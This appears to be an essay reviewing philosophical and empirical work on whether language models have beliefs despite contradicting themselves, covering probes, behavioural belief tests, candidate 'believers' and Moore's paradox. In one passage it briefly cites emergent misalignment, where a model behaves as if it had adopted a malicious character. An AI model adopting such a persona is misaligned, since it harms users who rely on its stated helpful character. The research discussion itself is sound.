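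A language model's corrections don't usually last. Its weights stay fixed during a conversation, so a contradiction that it corrects in one conversation can return in the next. This makes models worse at improving their beliefs, but it doesn't show that they have none. A man with severe amnesia might forget every correction by the next morning and still believe that Paris is in France.

Another difference between people and models is harder to dismiss. Lewis is answerable for both what he said in the street and what he said on the train. When two conversations with a model conflict, it isn't clear who, if anyone, made both claims.

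### Irrational or arational?

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks rules that apply to her, while a toaster is arational because no such rules apply to it. People who argue from inconsistency treat models as arational, but their evidence might only show that models are irrational.

They decide which rules apply by asking what a model's internal states are supposed to do. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant hasn't made a mistake if she isn't one, but someone who believes it has, because a false belief is defective. Pretraining only aims to make a model predict text, so a false internal state that improved the predictions would not be defective. They therefore argue that a model with no further training has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Such a model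 isn't required to be consistent either, since it learns from text full of contradictions, while people learn from a world that contains none.

Later training can change this. If developers reward a model for being truthful, its internal states acquire the function of being true and may become beliefs. Consistency then matters for the same reason it mattered for Ana, whose incoherent credences were sure to be less accurate than Ben's.

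A contradiction is hard to interpret because the model may have failed to be rational, or it may have succeeded in learning from inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest telling these apart by controlling how inconsistent the training text is. In a related experiment, they trained a new model on such text, and its probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the text. They take this as support for the view that rational norms affect models, but a model that only learned to match its text would do the same.

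On this view, consistency doesn't determine whether a model has beliefs. An inconsistent model might have many if it was trained to be truthful, while a model trained only to predict text would have none, even if it were perfectly consistent.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, put less weight on the goal of training. A system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, whether or not their opinions were true, but people still track the truth in many areas. If a state can be a belief only when the process behind it aimed at truth, human beliefs might not qualify either. Hofweber and colleagues themselves mention a related problem with human feedback, which is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

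### Four criteria

Researchers can find out what a person thinks by offering her bets. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't collect its winnings and might not care about them if it could. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number inside it. They therefore propose to look for beliefs among a model's internal states, and they consider a state more belief-like the better it meets four criteria:

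- Accuracy: the state distinguishes true claims from false ones.
- Coherence: the confidence it encodes fits together, so that high confidence in a claim goes with low confidence in its negation.
- Uniformity: it marks truth in the same way across different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

All four criteria are matters of degree. A lapse in coherence makes a state less like a belief but doesn't rule it out as one, and a coherent state that the model never used would be a poor candidate for a belief.

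Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the criteria using probes trained on the main flow of activations through a model and on individual attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy but only moderately on coherence. They also did well on use, because shifting the activations in the direction a probe associated with truth reliably changed the model's behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found directions that marked truth in the same way across subjects, though a probe trained on only one subject might not have. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads.

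A language model whose representations of truth are highly accurate and strongly affect its output, but are only moderately coherent, is roughly like a person who knows a lot and hasn't checked how it all fits together. It is unlike a book, because nobody can change what a book does next by altering how it represents truth.

A model's answers can also be less accurate than the information inside it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy by reading a middle layer of Llama 3 8B. In later layers, the information either disappeared or became harder to read. So when a model contradicts itself, the error may arise between its internal assessment of a claim and its answer, as when someone who knows a date says the wrong one.

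### One number behind sixteen answers

The economist Alex Smolin and the machine-learning researcher Bryan Wilder looked for beliefs in models' behaviour instead. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published in September 2026, they gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas:

- Medicine: does this patient have chronic kidney disease?
- A game called Werewolf: is this player secretly the werewolf?
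- Social science: which of two versions of a survey experiment will produce the higher average response?

Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range and on a verbal scale. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to vote the player out of the game. The other twelve set conditions for the decision. The model had to act if the probability was above a given threshold, weigh missed cases against false alarms, or accept or refuse a bet. Smolin and Wilder matched these conditions so that all three forms called for the same decision. For example, if missed cases are twice as bad as false alarms, an agent who wants the best average result should act when the probability is above one third. The same threshold applies to accepting a bet that wins two points or loses one.

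If a model has a degree of belief about a case, its answers to all 16 questions should depend on it. Smolin and Wilder therefore used some of the answers to infer a single number for each case, z, and then used z to predict the other answers. One number can encode almost any behaviour if researchers may decode it however they like, so they allowed only a simple link between z and each yes-or-no decision:

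logit P(act) = a + b × logit(z), where b is positive.

The constants a and b can differ between questions but not between cases. Because b is positive, a higher z always makes the model more likely to act. The researchers fitted the constants on one group of cases and tested the predictions on another.

The researchers scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction puts two cases in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.80 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two numbers for each case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate on an area and a form of question that the researchers hadn't used for fitting. A single stated probability from one of these models gave over 90% of the predictive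 power of all its other answers together.

The clearest difference between a capable model and Batson's book is that one of the model's answers can help predict another. A model's estimate of a patient's risk helps predict whether it will recommend a test, but the book's praise of pizza on page 5 doesn't help predict what is on page 17.

### How a shared belief can produce conflicting decisions

A model can pass this test and still make decisions that conflict. Suppose a model follows an instruction to test patients whose risk is above one third, but is biased against betting. Its degree of belief must be above 0.55 before it takes a bet that wins two points or loses one.

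| Model's degree of belief that the patient is ill | Told to test above one third | Offered the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Doesn't test | Refuses |
| 0.40 | Tests | Refuses |
| 0.70 | Tests | Accepts |

The two decisions about the middle patient conflict, because the bet is favourable whenever the probability is above one third. But both columns depend on the same number, and an observer who knew how the model treats bets could predict all six decisions. If the model had no shared belief, it might just as easily bet on the first patient and refuse to bet on the last.

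Smolin and Wilder found differences of this kind in weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief before they would bet. The differences largely disappeared in the strongest model. They suggest that even the weaker models can have degrees of belief, but don't turn them into probabilities and decisions in a uniform way. (A person who refuses a favourable bet because she hates losing has the same kind of gap between her beliefs and her choices.)

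They also accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that models have beliefs. A spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk from age and blood pressure, and used the result to answer all 16 questions, would get a nearly perfect score. The spreadsheet couldn't play Werewolf, but a sceptic can reply that a wider range of skills doesn't turn calculation into belief. The test also doesn't show that a model keeps an opinion about a patient from one question to the next. The model reads the record afresh each time, and its answers may agree because it processes the same record in much the same way.

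In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) object more generally that researchers who try to interpret AI systems mistake statistical abstractions for real things. This objection applies directly to z, which Smolin and Wilder inferred from answers without looking for it inside the models. It is less convincing against a direction in a model's activations if altering that direction changes the model's behaviour.

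The concordance scores compare a model's answers with one another, not with the facts, so a model whose answers were consistent but wrong about every patient would also score well.

### Whose belief is it?

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the things that might have beliefs when someone talks to a language model.

| Candidate | What it is | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The network and its weights, wherever they run | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
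| The hardware | A particular chip or server | One conversation can move between servers, and one server can run many conversations |
| The instance | The model in one conversation | Some services switch to another model partway through |
| The thread | The whole conversation, whichever models take part | It may combine very different systems |
| The persona | A character, such as the helpful assistant | It may be only a product of role-play |

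Chalmers favours the thread as the believer. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance, but also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, either within one conversation or across many with the same model. Part of their evidence is emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves as if it had adopted a malicious new character. Batson similarly said that a user might be talking to Claude until it "wanders off" and something else takes its place.

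The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. He argues that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries forward a great deal of internal information. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token at position 101, it can draw on

8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions = 64,000

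separate streams of information from earlier in the text. That is far more than the words themselves display. But a model can recompute all of it from the transcript and its weights, so Birch could answer that it doesn't add a new connection.

How inconsistent the believer is depends on which candidate we choose. If the believer is the model, it contradicts itself when it says the aether exists in one conversation and denies it in another. If each instance is a separate believer, the two instances disagree, as two people might. Several philosophers use consistency to choose between the candidates. Chalmers wants the right one to have coherent apparent beliefs, and Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman look for entities whose behaviour a simple and coherent set of beliefs would predict.

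Goldstein and Lederman add that we shouldn't divide the system too finely. Otherwise, anyone could remove every contradiction by inventing a new believer for each answer, just as a theorist could invent a new fragment of Lewis's mind after every surprising remark.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to the instance. They had a model reason about a case five separate times without settling on a number, then continued from each piece of reasoning several times and asked for a probability. If the belief belonged entirely to the model, the probability shouldn't depend on which piece of reasoning preceded it. If it belonged entirely to the instance, answers that followed the same reasoning should agree closely, and answers that followed different reasoning should have little in common.

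The results, from Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, fell in between. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which reasoning they followed. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, but answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted them better. So a model's weights seem to give its instances a shared starting point, and each instance's reasoning then partly determines its decision. Similarly, two doctors who trained at the same medical school might disagree about a patient.

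### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, since it often rains without a particular person knowing, but it is absurd to assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert a claim present themselves as believing it. A chatbot comes close to saying such a sentence when it names Canberra as Australia's capital and adds that, as a language model, it has no beliefs. Either it wasn't asserting anything about Canberra or the disclaimer is wrong.

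Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models understand what is wrong with Moore's sentences. They took 200 simple claims and had an imaginary speaker, Robin, add one of three endings to each:

- "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentence most often, Moore's sentence less often, and the outright contradiction least often. People also consider Moore's sentences more acceptable than contradictions, as Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández found in six experiments with 600 participants (*Moore perspective-taking*, 2026).

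The models' answers depended on the context as well as the wording. In another version, a teacher asked Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, so she no longer presented herself as believing it. With reasoning turned on, this change raised acceptance of Moore's sentence by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for the ordinary sentence.

Zheng and colleagues then compared how the models predict what a speaker will say with how they interpret what a speaker has said. Suppose Robin has seen good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but is convinced that it isn't. When asked what she would say, most of the models answered that she would say the walkway isn't safe, and ruled out "It's safe, but I don't believe it is." But when given that second sentence and asked what situation Robin might be in, they often accepted the one described here. Such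 mismatches became more common when the models reasoned at length. The reasoning of Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models usually named Moore. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a demand on speakers.

This is another inconsistency, but it is weak evidence that models lack beliefs. Ron is just as inconsistent, since he plays chess well but gives terrible advice about it, and he clearly has beliefs about chess. The experiment also tests whether models understand Robin's beliefs, not whether they have beliefs of their own. Young children believe many things before they can see what is odd about Moore's sentence. And 11 of the 12 models were open-weight and modest in size, so the most capable models might do better.

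### What inconsistency shows on each account of belief

Fodor thought that a mind could store contradictory sentences, so on a representationalist account like his, contradictory answers don't show that a model has no beliefs. Whether it has beliefs depends on whether it has internal states that represent claims and guide what it does. Mendozza and Søgaard provide some evidence that large models have such states, although a direction in a model's activations that separates truth from falsehood is not the same as a stored sentence.

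Dispositionalists would consider one belief at a time. A model fits most of the pattern of someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France if it gives the right answer, relies on it when planning a trip and rejects a false alternative. Slocum and colleagues' model used the false law of gravity in calculations but could find the error in a text that stated it, so it fits only part of the pattern for believing it. There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the model believed the law. On Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism, a model without private thoughts and feelings would fit the pattern only in part, however consistent it was.

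The argument from inconsistency is strongest for interpretationists, who think that to have beliefs is to behave as beliefs would predict. If a model's answers formed no pattern, there would be nothing to interpret. The answers of the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested did form a pattern, at least for single decisions of the kind they studied, though those of early language models may well not have. An interpretationist should therefore accept that the best models have some beliefs, unless she thinks belief also requires something that the experiment didn't test, such as stable desires or plans.

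Bergamaschi Ganapini's requirement is harder to apply because nobody has established that models reliably try to restore coherence when they notice a contradiction. Some models may do this while others don't.

None of these accounts supports concluding that a language model has no beliefs at all because some of its answers contradict each other. But contradictions can show that a model lacks a belief on a particular question, which is how Ren and colleagues used them.

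Suppose a model gives five different years for a minor battle, all between 1809 and 1814. It probably has no belief about the exact year, but it may still believe the battle took place during the Napoleonic Wars. A person who half remembers a history lesson could be in the same position. Likewise, GPT-4o seems not to have settled on a number when it played twenty questions. Yet it never contradicted itself about the numbers, which would have been very unlikely without stable information about which numbers are even or greater than five.
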